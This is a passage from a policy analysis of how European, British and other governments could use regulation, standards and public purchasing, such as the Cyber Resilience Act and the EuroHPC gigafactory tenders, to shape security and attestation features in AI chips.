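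An unofficial guide, cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, divides the essential requirements into required properties of the product and procedures for handling vulnerabilities. For example, a product must reach the market with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and must protect the confidentiality of data. The manufacturer must handle new vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Nvidia, which took in about $216 billion in the year to January 2026, 2.5 percent would be about $5.4 billion.

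These requirements protect the chip's owner but do not say which technology to use. The confidentiality requirement gives encryption of data in storage and in transit as examples, but does not specify how to protect data during processing, so Nvidia could probably comply without offering confidential computing on every chip. Nvidia also writes the risk assessment that determines how the requirements apply to its product, and it can omit a requirement if it justifies doing so. A European authority could dispute that justification, but it would have to argue that the GPU was not secure enough rather than simply point to a missing feature.

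### Which class a GPU belongs to

The essential requirements are the same for every product. A product's class determines who checks them, a procedure known as conformity assessment.

| Class | Examples | How the manufacturer shows compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most products | Its own assessment |
| Important, class I | Microprocessors and custom chips with security functions, network cards | Its own assessment where it follows recognised standards, an outside one where it does not |
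| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors, software that runs virtual machines | An outside assessment or a European certificate |
| Critical | Trusted Platform Modules, payment terminals | A European certificate if the Commission requires one, otherwise as for class II |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes each category in detail, and none of the descriptions mentions GPUs or AI accelerators. The microprocessor category covers chips that carry out "central processing functions", whereas a GPU works beside the central processor. Another category covers chips designed for a specific function or application, which fits Google's AI chips better than Nvidia's, since Nvidia's run many kinds of software.

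To fall into either category, a chip must also have security functions meant to protect other products, networks or services. Nvidia's confidential computing mainly protects work on the GPU itself, although attestation helps the rest of a system check whether the GPU is trustworthy. A GPU therefore looks more like a default product than a class I product, but a regulator could reasonably disagree. AMD expects its processors with security features to fall into class I and does not mention its GPUs separately.

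The difference may be small for Nvidia, because it could assess its own GPU in either class if suitable standards existed and it followed them.

The small security processor inside a GPU does not change the GPU's class. The European Commission gives the example of a news app that contains a web browser, which does not become a class I product even though browsers belong to class I. The same security processor sold separately could face much stricter treatment. It would be a class II product if its designers intended it to resist moderately skilled attackers, and it could count as critical if they intended it to resist more skilled ones.

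For flexHEG, this has the odd result that European law would require closer scrutiny of an outsider's safety component than of the chip producer's own. A European company that sold a tamper-resistant guarantee processor would need an outside assessment, while Nvidia could build a similar processor into its GPU and perhaps assess the whole product itself. A modified network card, the component outsiders could most easily change, would be in class I.

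The Commission could correct this by adding AI accelerators to the important or critical list. It would use a delegated act, a secondary rule that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Adding them to the important list would normally come with at least a year's notice. To list them as critical, the Commission would have to show, for instance, that essential services depend heavily on these chips, which is becoming easier to argue. It could then require a European certificate if a suitable scheme existed.

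Moving GPUs to a stricter class would let European laboratories examine them, so the EU would learn more about the security Nvidia already provides. But the essential requirements would stay the same, and Nvidia would not have to add location verification or accept a European root certificate.

### What a single member state can add

A member state cannot keep a GPU that complies with the Act off its market by demanding further technical security features. Only the EU can add such requirements. Otherwise, Nvidia might face different demands from each of the 27 member states.

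Governments have more freedom to regulate how people use the chips. EU law lets member states set extra security requirements for buying or using a product for specific purposes, if these are necessary and proportionate. They can do the same for technology used by organisations that NIS2 classes as essential or important, including medium-sized and large cloud companies. Germany could not forbid the sale of GPUs that lack confidential computing, but it could probably require hospitals to process patient records only on GPUs that have it switched on.

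Such a rule would work well for features that Nvidia already offers. If Germany required a feature that no chip had, its hospitals would suffer first, and Nvidia would notice only if enough customers stopped buying. The Act also allows national restrictions based on non-technical concerns, such as who controls a supplier. A government that distrusted American chips could use this to exclude them, but it would then need chips from elsewhere.

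### The AI Act's security duty

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to chips sold in Europe, but a developer can train its model on chips sold elsewhere. Article 55 of the AI Act partly closes this gap by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models (generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations) to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies to models offered in the EU, wherever the developer trains or runs them.

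The EU's voluntary code of practice names specific hardware, though the article does not. The code calls for developers to encrypt unreleased model parameters in storage and transit, and to hold the keys on a Trusted Platform Module. While the parameters are in use, it calls for confidential computing on attested hardware "as appropriate". A developer that signs the code therefore has to consider these features, but can decide that they do not suit a particular case. A developer that does not sign can show by other means that its security is adequate.

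Europe has perhaps 5 percent of the world's AI computing, but the few developers covered by Article 55 use a far larger share. They are also among the customers chip designers most want to please. If all of them asked for better protection of models during training, Nvidia would have a strong reason to put it in the standard product, and chips sold outside Europe would then have it too. This is the best route in current European law to changing the chip sold worldwide, which is the highest degree of influence.

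It would be hard to prove that the AI Act caused such a change. Developers already want to stop rivals and foreign intelligence services from stealing their models, and Nvidia offered confidential computing on the H100 before the code existed. The duty also has less force for openly released models, whose parameters anyone can download.

Article 55 provides much less support for features that constrain the chip's owner. Developers must document how much computing they used for training, and the Commission can ask for more information or evaluate a model itself. But the Commission has no explicit power to require that chips keep a signed record. A later version of the code could recommend such records as good evidence, and some developers might adopt them to shorten disputes with the regulator.

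### Server efficiency and the Cybersecurity Act

The EU has set numerical requirements for data-centre hardware before. Its ecodesign rules for servers, Regulation 2019/424, have applied since March 2020. Since January 2023, a common type of server power supply has had to deliver at least 96 percent of the electricity it draws at half load. Manufacturers must also provide a way to delete data securely and offer free security updates for firmware until at least eight years after they sell the last unit of a model.

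These rules show that the EU can write precise hardware requirements for products designed mostly by foreign companies. They are a weaker precedent for AI chips, because the limits on idle power and the minimum efficiency scores exempt high-performance computing servers and servers with built-in accelerators such as GPUs. The rules were also easier to set because regulators could measure power efficiency with established tests and better power supplies were already on sale. The law's purpose is environmental, so it suits a requirement for longer firmware support much better than one for attestation.

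The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 created the EU's system of certification schemes, which are voluntary unless another law makes them compulsory. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement that would speed up the writing of new schemes, which would normally take 12 months. A scheme for confidential computing on GPUs would give hospitals and ministries a specific certification to ask for. The proposal would also allow the EU to restrict components from high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, taking into account the influence of foreign governments.

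The restrictions on suppliers are mainly a response to Chinese telecoms equipment. In principle, the EU could use them against any supplier it distrusted, but only to keep a chip out, not to have it changed. Neither part of the proposal would let the EU require chips to transmit information about their owners.

### Whether European law could constrain the owner

European law sometimes requires people to install a device that reports on them. Most heavy lorries must have a tachograph, a sealed recorder of driving time that inspectors can read. Newer models also record the lorry's position by satellite and can alert roadside inspectors by radio to possible tampering. The Commission lists tachographs as critical products, so they face the strictest level of assessment.

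EU law already requires tachographs in lorries, so requiring a similar device for AI chips would have a precedent. The device could record how much computing a training run used, or confirm that a chip was still in the data centre to which its owner had assigned it. But the EU required tachographs through a specific law with a clear purpose, road safety and fair working conditions. Europe also makes both lorries and tachographs, so the precedent is little evidence of whether Nvidia would cooperate.

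The Cyber Resilience Act could not take the place of such a law. It requires products to collect no more data than their purpose needs, and to let users opt out when a product records its own activity for security purposes. These rules are sensible for a security camera, but a check on an AI chip cannot constrain an owner who can switch it off.

The EU would also need a legal basis for a new law. The Cyber Resilience Act is based on the EU's power to remove barriers within its single market. A rule for checking the computing figures that developers report under the AI Act might use the same power, especially if member states were starting to write different rules. Location verification to prevent smuggling fits better under trade policy, which is the basis for the EU's export controls. A rule justified purely by national security would have the weakest legal basis, because the EU treaties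 leave national security to each member state.

The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security and those designed to process classified information. It does not require anyone to supply information if disclosing it would harm a member state's essential security interests. A European location rule would probably need similar exceptions. France might accept location checks in commercial data centres but refuse to let anyone outside its government know where its military keeps its GPUs.

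Data protection law is a limited obstacle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people, and the location of a GPU in a Frankfurt data centre is normally information about a company's equipment. The GDPR would apply to a feature that recorded which employee or customer ran each job. A proportionate European law could still provide grounds for collecting that data, but an American law could not do so by itself.

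The same location check could therefore be easier to defend in Europe if the EU required it than if the United States did. However, privacy law would give European governments little reason to object to a check that reported only that a chip was still in Germany.

### Who writes the supporting standards

The Cyber Resilience Act leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from European standards bodies. Products that meet these standards are presumed to comply.

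The two main bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the general standards in a joint working group. In September 2025, the group's three project teams were meeting for a combined total of more than 16 hours a week, according to *JTC13 WG9 Update* (Kokx, 2025). A large company can spare an engineer for that more easily than a hospital or a small ministry can. AMD says it is taking part to help shape the requirements.

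A separate CENELEC committee, TC 47X, writes the standards for chips. CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026) is the closest to what an AI chip would need. It has sections on identifying and authenticating the device, starting it securely, updating it, isolating one program from another and storing secrets. A standard for attestation on GPUs would need much the same sections. The overview published with the draft mentions connected devices, industrial automation and medical instruments, but not data centres.

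The draft would do little to constrain a chip's owner. According to BSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities*, the British standards body's summary of the project, the draft covers attacks through software and networks, with no claim of physical tamper-resistance. A location check has to withstand the owner, who can open the server and take as long as necessary. The committee is preparing two stricter standards, though no law requires a GPU to meet either: CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026) and, for smartcards and similar devices, CENELEC's *prEN 50764:2026* (2026).

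Consultation on all three drafts closed in April 2026, and the listed publication date is February 2027, ten months before the Act's main duties apply. DKE's *CRA-Normungsprojekte* (2026), a German list of these projects, divides the process into eight stages, ending with a review by consultants and a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer gets the legal benefit only after that last stage. If the standards were late, makers of class I chips would need outside assessments, so chip companies have a good reason to help finish them. The working group's stated aim is to let manufacturers assess their own chips, according to iTeh Standards' *WG 01*.

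The committee's priorities would make a specifically European demand difficult. CENELEC's *CLC/TC 47X Business Plan* (2023) says the industry wants uniform rules so that global markets do not split into "regional" versions. The committee also plans to adopt standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), CENELEC's worldwide counterpart. These priorities would help a requirement spread once Europe and the industry had agreed on it, but they would also give the industry an argument against anything that only Europe wanted, such as a separate set of certificates.

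The committee also hoped to write standards to support the EU's Chips Act, including some on whether chips are traceable and trustworthy. The European Commission's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), proposed in June, would repeal and replace that law.

### How the Commission controls standards bodies

The Commission keeps some power after it delegates this work. In *European standardization in flux*, the political scientists Hennessy and Mügge used more than 50 documents and ten off-the-record interviews to examine how it controls the bodies that write standards for the AI Act. Their evidence concerns AI standards, not chip standards, but CENELEC is involved in both under the same law.

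The Commission has considerable formal powers: it decides which standards to request, and it can withhold legal recognition from a standard that fails to meet the law's requirements. Since a 2022 amendment, only national standards bodies can take decisions on the standards it requests. The Commission had complained that some multinationals had more votes in ETSI than the organisations representing all interested parties. The Commission also provides money, although this has become less important for ETSI. ETSI's support from the EU and four neighbouring countries fell from just over €3 million in 2021 to just under €1.5 million in 2023.

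After a standards body accepts a request, the Commission formally has no say over the text. In practice, it has followed the work on AI standards much more closely than usual because they affect fundamental rights. Participants said its officials had objected to drafts that did not fit the AI Act. Hennessy and Mügge treat these accounts cautiously because the meetings are confidential. They also warn that too much interference could damage the legitimacy of the whole system.

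One official said that knowledge and good arguments, not political pressure, sway these committees. If so, European officials would be at a disadvantage on AI chips, because few participants could contradict Nvidia's engineers. The Commission has even less influence over the IEC, whose standards CENELEC often adopts.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same legal effect as the standards it requested if the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Threatening to use this power may be more useful than using it, because the Commission would still need engineers to write the text. Common specifications also describe one way to meet the Act's existing requirements, so the Commission could not use them to add a new duty.

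### Which laboratories could test an AI chip

Europe is better equipped to test chips than to design them. Laboratories such as CEA-Leti in Grenoble, SGS Brightsight in Delft and TÜV Informationstechnik in Essen have experience evaluating the secure chips in bank cards and passports. They try to extract secret keys by measuring power use, disturbing the chip with lasers or probing its circuits. The EU's first cybersecurity certification scheme, EUCC, builds on the Common Criteria, the international method used in much of this work.

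These laboratories could probably assess the security processor in a GPU, its firmware and its attestation reports if Nvidia supplied the design documents and source code. Makers of bank-card chips supply such material because their customers insist on a certificate. Nvidia does not yet have a comparable reason to do so, and it could assess a default product itself.

Checking the whole chip for hidden circuits would be much harder. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, far more than the chip in any bank card. A laboratory could take a few samples apart and examine selected areas, but it would need the original design to know what should be there. European research institutes such as imec have the microscopes and experience with advanced manufacturing processes. They do not routinely certify products, so a government would have to pay them to build the service.

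Some useful tests are cheap. In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham in England built a device for about $50 that sits between a processor and its memory. They used it to break Intel's and AMD's confidential computing protections on some server processors. The attack requires physical access to the server, and the manufacturers do not promise to withstand attacks of that kind. But a cloud company has that access, and so does an owner who wants to defeat a location check.

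A small European team can therefore find weaknesses that affect both kinds of feature without a new law or the designer's permission. Publishing them puts pressure on the designer to improve its product for everyone. But the team cannot demand a particular repair, and may have to wait for the next generation of chips to get one.

### The United Kingdom, Singapore and Malaysia

Britain's law on connected devices covers consumer products, so it does not apply to data-centre GPUs. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to bring large data centres under the country's network security rules. Regulators with such powers could ask operators to use security features their chips already have. Although Britain no longer votes on EU law, British companies that sell hardware in the EU may also have to follow the Cyber Resilience Act, as HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience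 Act Commission clarifies important and critical product categories* points out.

Singapore also regulates the operators. In 2024 it extended its Cybersecurity Act to major cloud and data-centre companies. It also issues its own Common Criteria certificates, which many other countries recognise up to a certain level, so it could certify the security functions of AI chips made elsewhere. It has been less willing to use its law to control where chips go. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, but the charge was fraud, for allegedly misleading the suppliers about who would use the servers.

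Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export high-performance AI chips of American origin or move them through the country. It introduced the rule when American officials were worried about smuggling through South-East Asia, so the rule is better evidence of American influence than of Malaysian. The permit applies to the shipment and does not require the chips to have any security features.

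## Public purchasing and shared development costs

A government that cannot legally require a safety feature can offer to pay for it. If the feature exists, the government can buy only from suppliers that provide it. If it does not exist yet, the government can help pay for the design or promise to buy the finished product. These arrangements often need no new law, and a supplier that signs the contract has agreed to deliver.

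A public buyer can make a feature a minimum requirement in a tender, which rules out every bid that lacks it. The buyer can also make it an award criterion that earns points, so a bidder can leave it out and make up the points elsewhere. A contract condition applies after the award, and the buyer might withhold payment until the chips produce valid attestation reports. Such conditions can become law, as in India, where the security tests for surveillance cameras began with public purchases.

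### Europe's planned purchases

The EU buys AI computing through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which pools money from the EU and participating countries. EuroHPC is turning public supercomputers into "AI Factories" for researchers, start-ups and public bodies. It is also planning much larger "gigafactories", which would train and run very large models.

*EU plans for AI (giga)factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025), a paper for the think tank CEPS, reports that the European Commission planned up to 25,000 advanced chips for each AI Factory and up to five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, gives the same figures in H100 equivalents. One newer chip can do the work of several H100s, so by that measure a gigafactory could reach 100,000 with far fewer chips.

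The existing sites differ greatly in size. LUMI in Finland has nearly 12,000 AMD GPUs and JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, while Luxembourg's planned system will have at least 2,100.

The plan for gigafactories has since grown from five to seven. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), published on 30 July, divides them into two lots:

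| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gigafactories | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum size at first, in H100 equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per gigafactory at first | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money for expansion, at most | €400 million | €800 million |

If all seven expanded to the minimum size, they would have:

(4 × 75,000) + (3 × 100,000) = 600,000 H100 equivalents

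That is 3.5 percent of Stanford HAI's estimated world total of 17.1 million, and the world total will be much larger by the time the sites open. The EU could contribute €5 billion, and participating countries must at least match its contribution, so public spending could reach €10 billion. Only €1 billion of the EU's money is firm, because the rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028.

Eighteen member states have signed the joint purchasing agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* (2026). Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but EuroHPC JU has moved the deadline to 3 December for the larger sites and to 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones, where governments needed more time to settle their budgets.

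### What the public buyer gets

Private consortia will choose and buy the gigafactories' chips and run the sites. Public authorities will buy computing time rather than chips, paying for five years from when a site starts working. This resembles an advance market commitment, a buyer's binding promise to purchase a product that meets a specification once it exists. Here the product is computing time, and the specification mostly covers the site's size, speed and ownership.

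EuroHPC estimates that each AI gigafactory will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. The EU may pay no more than 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment. If the participating countries pay the same share, public money covers at most about a third of that cost, and private investors and customers have to provide the rest. This limits what public funders can demand, because the investors might refuse a feature that made the chips slower or harder to rent out.

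EuroHPC has more direct control when it buys the machine itself. EuroHPC JU's *Acquisition, delivery, installation and maintenance of hardware and software of Discoverer++* (2026) says that the joint undertaking will own Discoverer++, an AI supercomputer planned for Sofia. It could therefore require a chip feature in the specification without persuading any private investors. But one supercomputer is a much smaller order than a gigafactory, so losing it would matter little to Nvidia.

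### Security features in the gigafactory tender

The minimum requirements for the gigafactories cover the number of chips, the power supply, the site's location and who controls it, but do not include any hardware security feature. EuroHPC requires an information security certificate, or a dated plan to get one, but the certificate covers an organisation's procedures, not its chips.

Confidential computing appears once in the scoring rules, where evaluators assess whether a bid complies with the EU's cybersecurity and AI laws and includes "confidential computing and data isolation features". This is one of 12 elements that together earn up to 15 of the 100 technical points. The technical score makes up 40 percent of the quality score, so all 12 elements are worth 6 percent of it:

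15 percent × 40 percent = 6 percent

Confidential computing and legal compliance together would be worth half a percent if evaluators weighted the elements equally, which they do not have to do. Speed in training and running models earns another 15 technical points, as much as all the service and security elements combined. Attestation and location verification do not appear in the security criteria.

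EuroHPC could have asked for more without waiting for new chips. Bidders have to offer the latest processors, and Nvidia's already support attestation and confidential computing. The contract could require operators to turn on both for public users and let a European authority run the verifier. Based on Asad and Grunseid's measurements, training on eight protected GPUs would lose at least 10 percent of its speed. A €200 million contract spent entirely on such training would therefore buy no more training than €180 million buys without protection. Many public users will run finished models instead, for which the loss would be much smaller.

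A feature that needs new circuits would come too late for the first phase, because each site has to open within 18 months of signing its contract. The expansion after 2027 is a more realistic target. But the consortia will sign framework contracts that cover both phases, and EU procurement law limits later changes to them. EuroHPC would therefore have to allow for the new requirement in the contracts before it signs them.

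The call does show that Europe can attach strong conditions to its money. EuroHPC restricted participation on security grounds, and the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement does not apply. Operators must screen everyone who uses the site, including customers of the American cloud companies that rent part of it. Foreign users who raise security concerns need approval from a body representing the public funders. Attested records of which software ran on which chips could support this screening, but EuroHPC leaves the method to the bidders.

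### A possible conflict with Nvidia's tracking

One of EuroHPC's data rules may affect Nvidia more than anything in the security criteria. For the site's core activities, operators must store and process all data, including metadata and telemetry (automatic reports about the equipment), within the EU and under the jurisdiction of a member state. Four months after EuroHPC published this rule, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence, which sends GPU data to Nvidia's cloud, compulsory for foreign neoclouds.

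A gigafactory operator that rents out GPUs looks much like a neocloud. If Nvidia applied its requirement to such an operator, and processed the data in the United States or let American authorities see it, the operator probably could not satisfy both Nvidia and EuroHPC. Nvidia might solve the problem by letting a European company run a separate version of the service, or by accepting inspections instead.

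Europe would then have obtained a local version of a monitoring service through a purchasing rule that does not mention chips. Europe would have some bargaining power, because the gigafactories are large orders and Nvidia has already made public commitments to European projects. But the rule has a large exception for cloud companies and other big customers that rent part of a site, which do not have to meet the data conditions for their own services. EuroHPC also gives points for complying with export controls, so a consortium that refused American checks could lose points elsewhere in its bid.

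### Bargaining separately or together

EuroHPC awards points to consortia that secure letters of intent from chip suppliers. Each consortium therefore has a reason to please Nvidia before the others do. Because chips are scarce, a bidder is unlikely to begin by asking for a new security feature.

The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, following the EU–US trade deal. The Brussels Times reports that the letters are meant to ensure that the consortia can get the hardware they need. The Commission could naturally have used them to ask for features on behalf of every buyer, but Europe seems to have concentrated on supply. That is understandable, because it gets more than 80 percent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure from abroad, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

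CEPS (2025) argues that the gigafactories' reliance on Nvidia would not end Europe's independence if users fully controlled the software that manages the chips. Kyosovska and Renda recommend buying GPUs from more than one supplier and requiring, or at least favouring, open-source designs. They doubt that Europe can expect a Brussels effect in digital technology, and think the best it can do for now is to buy American while gradually building European alternatives.

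*Open standards for Europe's AI Gigafactories*, an open letter from March 2026, asked for the tender to require documented interfaces between hardware and software, so that European chips arriving in 2028 or 2030 could fit into the sites. A documented interface for attestation would similarly let a European verifier check chips from several companies. EuroHPC stated a preference instead of a requirement. It wants a European-controlled software system within four years of opening, using open-source software and open standards as much as possible, and only encourages bidders to consider European chips.

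### Two proposed European laws

Later tenders may have firmer rules to draw on, because the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four levels of assurance for public bodies to use when they buy cloud and AI services. The levels' effect on hardware would depend on what they test. A level that required verified confidential computing would oblige cloud companies to turn it on for government work, while one that covered only a company's ownership and the location of its data could leave the chips unchanged.

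Chips Act 2.0, which the European Commission proposed in June 2026, could support European suppliers of security components, including a guarantee processor. But this support would not create customers unless public buyers also asked for these components.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the text of both laws, and they often change the Commission's proposals substantially. EuroHPC plans to award the first gigafactory contracts in 2027, so the new laws are more likely to influence the second phase than the first.

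### The United Kingdom's purchase commitment

Britain announced a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan on 8 June 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI* sets aside £750 million for a national supercomputer due in 2030, of which £400 million will buy new kinds of chips. That includes £150 million committed in advance to buying novel chips from start-ups and British designers.

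techUK's *Government announces UK AI hardware plan*, from the British technology industry's trade association, calls this an expanded advance market commitment for high-performance inference chips. A further purchase of up to £250 million in specialised hardware will follow. techUK's summary mentions performance and novelty but no security requirement.

The £400 million would make little difference to Nvidia. At the exchange rate the government uses, it is about $550 million, or 0.5 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the three months to October 2026. It would matter far more to a start-up. Fractile and Olix, two British chip companies that the government singles out, have raised a little over £320 million between them. An order for £150 million could decide whether a company of that size succeeds.

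Start-ups are also easier to influence because their designs are less settled. A company that has not finished its first chip could include an open attestation scheme from the beginning, whereas Nvidia would have to change a system its customers already use. Britain could ask for such a scheme in the tender for the advance commitment. This would give other buyers a working example to copy, although few would switch from Nvidia for the sake of attestation.

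The plan does not guarantee that the money will stay in Britain. Raconteur's *UK AI funding* points out that the government has not required the chips to come from British companies, and that foreign owners control several prominent British chip firms. Where the money goes matters less for safety than for jobs, because a foreign supplier could meet a British specification just as well.

The government is also becoming an investor. In November, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced public investment in Fractile. A shareholder with a small stake can encourage a company to take security seriously but does not control the design. The government could more easily enforce security requirements that were clearly specified in a purchase contract.

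### An example of sharing the cost

Suppose a new safety feature costs $100 million to design, a hypothetical figure. The Commission's original plan for five gigafactories would have needed at least 500,000 chips if each chip counted as one H100. Shared among all of them, the design would add:

$100 million ÷ 500,000 = $200 a chip

Spread over 500,000 H100s, the $100 million design would cost $200 a chip, or about 0.7 percent of a $27,000 price. The amount per chip would rise if the sites used fewer, faster processors. If each processor did the work of four H100s, the sites would need only 125,000, and the design would cost $800 a chip. The total would still be $100 million, which is tiny compared with the €20 billion or more that five gigafactories would cost.

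Cost is therefore a weak reason for Europe not to ask for the feature. But paying for the design does not determine what the producer will do with it. One case in the earlier model of a producer's choice, which uses invented figures, illustrates this: Europe buys a tenth of the chips, supply is short and the feature adds $50 to each chip.

| Choice | Cost to the producer without European money | Cost if Europe pays for the design |
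|---|---|---|
| Put the feature in every chip | $350 million | $250 million |
| Make a European version | $325 million | $225 million |
| Leave Europe | $250 million | $250 million |

Without help, the producer would leave the European market. With the $100 million, it would stay but make a separate version for Europe. The design costs the same whether the producer sells the feature in one region or everywhere, so paying for the design gives the producer no added reason to choose worldwide adoption over a local version.

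To change the chip sold worldwide, Europe would have to attach a condition to the money. In this example, the worldwide option costs $25 million more than the European version. If Europe offered a bonus slightly above that amount for putting the feature in every chip, the producer would prefer to do so. Europeans would be paying for the safety of everyone else's chips, which could still be worthwhile if they feared dangerous training runs abroad.

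### Why the money does not oblige the producer

A producer can decline the offer. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $100 million about every two hours at its October 2026 rate of sales. Its experienced chip designers are much harder to replace than the money, and designing a new security circuit would take some of their time away from improving the next chip's speed. If the work delayed a product by one day, it would postpone more than $1 billion in revenue.

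The public contribution would also have to outweigh the risks of adding a new feature. A flaw in the feature could give attackers a way into every chip that contained it. Customers might distrust a component that a foreign government had paid for. Washington could object to the feature or refuse to license exports of chips that included it. Europe could offer to cover some of Nvidia's resulting costs, but it could not override Washington's decision.

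The order for the chips is a better bargaining tool than the subsidy. At $27,000 each, 500,000 chips would cost $13.5 billion, about an eighth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter. If Europe made the feature a condition of the whole order, Nvidia would risk losing the sale. But Nvidia could sell those chips to other customers as long as the shortage lasted, and Europe would have to be willing to leave its gigafactories half empty if Nvidia refused.

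AMD and Qualcomm might be more receptive because they sell far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. An order of this size could attract customers and software developers to a smaller supplier. Europe could award points for attestation that works with European certificates and let the three companies compete. The points would have to be worth much more than half a percent, and the consortia would need to accept the cost of moving software away from Nvidia's CUDA.

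### Joint cryptographic validation by the United States and Canada

The United States and Canada have jointly tested cryptographic products since 1995 through the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which covers hardware and software that encrypts data, signs messages or stores keys. NIST runs the programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of Canada's signals intelligence agency.

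A manufacturer pays an accredited private laboratory to test its product against FIPS 140-3, and officials from the two governments review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate. American federal agencies must use validated products when they use cryptography to protect sensitive but unclassified information. This demand makes the certificate valuable to companies around the world, and the programme has issued thousands.

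This arrangement lets governments influence hardware cheaply, because they pay for the reviewers while manufacturers pay for the tests and any changes to their products. Canada gained a role in a system that suppliers already had to use, and its own smaller market probably would not have been enough to create one. Europe might seek a similar arrangement for attestation on AI chips, with European and American officials reviewing the same laboratory reports.

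Joint testing gives a partner limited control because the standard is American. The list of approved methods included a random-number generator that many cryptographers suspected of containing an American backdoor. It was on the list from 2006 until NIST advised against using it in 2013. A certificate shows only that a product follows the standard, so Canada's part in the reviews did not protect against a weakness in the standard.

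Outsiders have sometimes influenced the standards more through expertise. In 2000, NIST chose an algorithm by two Belgian cryptographers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, as the American encryption standard after an open international competition. Computers everywhere now use it. A similar competition for an attestation scheme would give European researchers a way to influence American chips if NIST or the chip companies agreed to adopt the winner.

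The programme has also been slow. In recent years manufacturers have waited more than a year for certificates, by which time they may have released a newer version of the product. Such delays would be a serious problem for AI chips, which change quickly. A joint programme would need enough reviewers from the start and a faster procedure for small firmware updates.

### CHERI and Digital Security by Design

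Britain's Digital Security by Design programme is a closer precedent for paying to develop a new hardware feature. It supported CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the American research institute SRI International. The American defence research agency DARPA had paid for much of the early work.

Programs find data in memory using pointers, which are essentially addresses. An ordinary processor has no record of how much data a pointer is supposed to reach, so a bug can let an attacker read or overwrite adjacent data. CHERI adds limits and permissions to each pointer, and the processor blocks any access that violates them.

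The British programme, announced in 2019, combined a planned £70 million of public money with £117 million from industry. Arm used part of the money to build Morello, a working prototype based on one of its server processors. The first boards reached companies and universities in January 2022.

Morello showed that the idea worked on a modern processor. Microsoft's security researchers had already estimated that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have stopped at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to the company in 2019. Capabilities Limited, founded by CHERI researchers, later adapted about six million lines of desktop software and had to change only 0.026 percent of them. Both results came from organisations involved in developing CHERI, but the second answered the important objection that customers would have to rewrite all their programs.

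Commercial adoption has been slower. Arm presented Morello as a research prototype and did not promise to put CHERI in its products. Smaller companies were the first to develop commercial products. Codasip, a European processor designer, announced a CHERI design for other companies to license in 2023. Microsoft released a version for small devices, and the British start-up SCI Semiconductor began developing a microcontroller based on it. These products are very different from the processors in most phones and servers.

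The government therefore got a prototype, trained engineers and evidence that the technology worked, but no commitment from Arm, the company that could have spread it most widely, even though Arm is British and helped to pay. Nvidia would have less reason to adopt a feature developed with European money. The programme also suggests that $100 million might be too little for a new AI chip feature. The planned £187 million paid for software and trials as well as hardware, but Arm would still have had to turn the prototype into a product.

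Public funding kept CHERI available for others. Its developers published the specification, so Codasip and SCI did not have to wait for Arm. A government that pays for an AI chip feature could likewise require the recipient to publish the design and let rivals use it. If Nvidia declined to build the feature, AMD or a start-up could try.

### Who pays for research on hardware-enabled mechanisms

Philanthropic organisations have supported some early work on mechanisms for AI chips. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, invited proposals on flexHEG. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, also sought proposals on hardware-enabled mechanisms. Such grants can pay for a prototype enclosure or a security test, but they are too small to put a feature into mass production.

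Chip companies have little reason to fund features that constrain a chip's owner or designs that several governments could inspect. Governments outside the producer countries could fund some of this work at modest cost. A few million pounds would pay for several university teams to attack the same prototype enclosure and publish their findings.

These jurisdictions could also pay for shared test facilities. The British plan includes £20 million to expand the Scaling Inference Lab, where companies can try new AI hardware in working servers. ARIA, a public research agency, runs the lab with CommonAI. The lab measures performance, but it could use the same machines to test how much an attestation scheme slows the hardware and whether the scheme keeps working through routine maintenance. Chip producers would find it harder to dismiss a feature as impractical after outsiders had run it under normal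 conditions.

### Who bears the risk and who controls the result

Grants, purchase commitments and jointly owned specifications divide the risk and the control differently:

| Arrangement | Who bears the risk | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder, which pays even if the design fails | Usually the recipient, unless the grant requires open publication |
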